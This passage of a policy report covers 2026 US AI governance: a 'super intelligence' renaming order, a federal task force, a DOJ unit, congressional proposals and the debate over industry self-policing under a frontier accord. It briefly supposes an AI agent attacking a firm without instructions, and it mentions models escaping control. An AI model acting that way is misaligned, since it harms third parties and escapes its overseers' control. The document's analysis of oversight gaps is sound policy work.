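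The renaming makes official warnings about loss of control harder to follow. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. Six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Under the executive branch's definition, a ban on super intelligence would also cover ordinary software such as spam filters. Officials who want to warn about systems that surpass human abilities now have no short term that agencies don't already use for such software. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, had to clarify for its newsletter's readers that the accord's title refers broadly to AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

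The order's call for legislative proposals could matter more. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump a proposed legal definition of super intelligence. He also had to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI, and propose matching changes to other laws. Only Congress could adopt these proposals. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) lists laws that a new definition might affect, including those that authorize NIST's work on AI standards and research at NSF and the Energy Department.

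A new definition could fix a gap in the statute, which refers to "human-defined objectives". In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz asked about systems that generate their own objectives. If Kratsios dropped "human-defined", the law would plainly cover such systems. But a narrower definition, limited to the most capable models, could leave some existing programs without a legal basis for their work on ordinary ones.

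By early December there was no public sign that he had delivered the proposal, but the order does not require publication, so he may have met the deadline privately. *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that on the day the proposal was due, Trump criticized a Fox News journalist for saying "artificial intelligence" and wrote that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, "will soon be making that term ['super intelligence'] mandatory". Any SEC rule would presumably apply to the companies it regulates, not to journalists.

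### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously led the SEC and served as a federal prosecutor in New York. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

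Politico obtained the group's charter. The White Rabbit Report's *The Task Force Is Real* (2026), a newsletter post relaying Politico's account, names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the officials named in these reports comes from NIST or CAISI, the agencies with the most published work on testing models.

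Trump told the Force to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). It has 120 days to report on risks, civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for models and overregulation. The report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement, though the charter allows an extension. Misaligned models could come under "risks" or "standards", but the reported list does not mention them specifically. No budget for the Force had become public by early December. Its members can draw on their own agencies' staff, so it can write a report without new money but could not pay for a testing program.

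The Justice Department's companion body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, has a clearer purpose. A memo of 13 October, made public on 5 November, created it to guard against misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists six tasks, including coordinating investigations, recommending enforcement priorities, acting as the department's contact with Clayton's group, and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force also absorbs an earlier one the department had set up to challenge state AI laws.

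When an agent attacks a firm without instructions, prosecutors looking for a person or company to charge have to ask whether the agent's developer broke the law by failing to prevent the attack. The memo's mention of unlawful conduct by companies is broad enough to cover such a case, but the memo is meant to protect American leadership in AI, which gives prosecutors little encouragement to charge a leading American developer.

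### November and December 2026

The Force made its first concrete demand around the start of December, when it gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the weekly briefing of the news site Transformer. This is the easiest part of the accord to check, since a company either has an outside auditor or does not. The Force has no evident power to punish a company that misses the deadline, but the administration has other means of pressure. In June it used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models.

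By then, Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that incoming committee chairs had promised to investigate AI companies. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Concern about data centers is largely about electricity bills and water, so the poll is weaker evidence of public alarm about models that escape control.

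Lieu, elected to the House Democratic leadership on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass his kill switch bill before the new members arrived in January. Members of Congress had also put forward three broader proposals by 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan; the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

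Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Giving the government the power to block a release after a bad evaluation would fill the largest gap in the accord, which leaves that decision to the company.

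Hashim and his co-authors also say that licensing would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If they are right, officials were already exercising something like approval over new models, although Executive Order 14409 created only a voluntary process and did not authorize licensing. Informal approval would give companies less certainty than a statute would, and the public less chance to learn what officials had tested.

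*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while one party controls Congress and the other controls the White House.

### The argument over self-policing

The administration argues that the companies know their systems best and that regulation would slow American innovation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance argued at the September meeting for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Days earlier, Kratsios had told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. He also described American efforts on model testing, cybersecurity and the prosecution of harmful uses.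 Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by the time of the accord, and a company can tighten its controls in a week. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step because the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to several rounds of review. Londono (2026), writing from a libertarian position in the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also welcomes the accord as a path toward a standard of self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

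The reported events at OpenAI are the best evidence against relying on the accord, under which an internal team finds problems and the company fixes them. If executives really did dismiss internal warnings, OpenAI already had people finding problems but lacked managers willing to fix them. An outside auditor and a board committee would make warnings harder to ignore if the warnings reached them, but the accord gives employees no way to go directly to either.

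Financial incentives add to the doubt. On the day of the signing, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu). A company in that position has a strong reason to prevent an embarrassing break-in, but also to keep training when an audit finds something ambiguous, because its competitors will do the same.

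Amodei, the most prominent signatory to have called for slower development, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The accord has no provision on the pace of development, which he and some other critics most wanted to change. Team Human, a campaign described in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Sanders and Casar would go further and ban the most advanced systems. Some critics fear that companies will build systems nobody knows how to control. Audits would not resolve that concern, because auditors would have no proven method for testing such systems.

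The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but did not say what would make them support doing so. A law that copied the four layers exactly would force companies to hire auditors and set up committees, but would still let them decide how much misbehavior by a model is acceptable.
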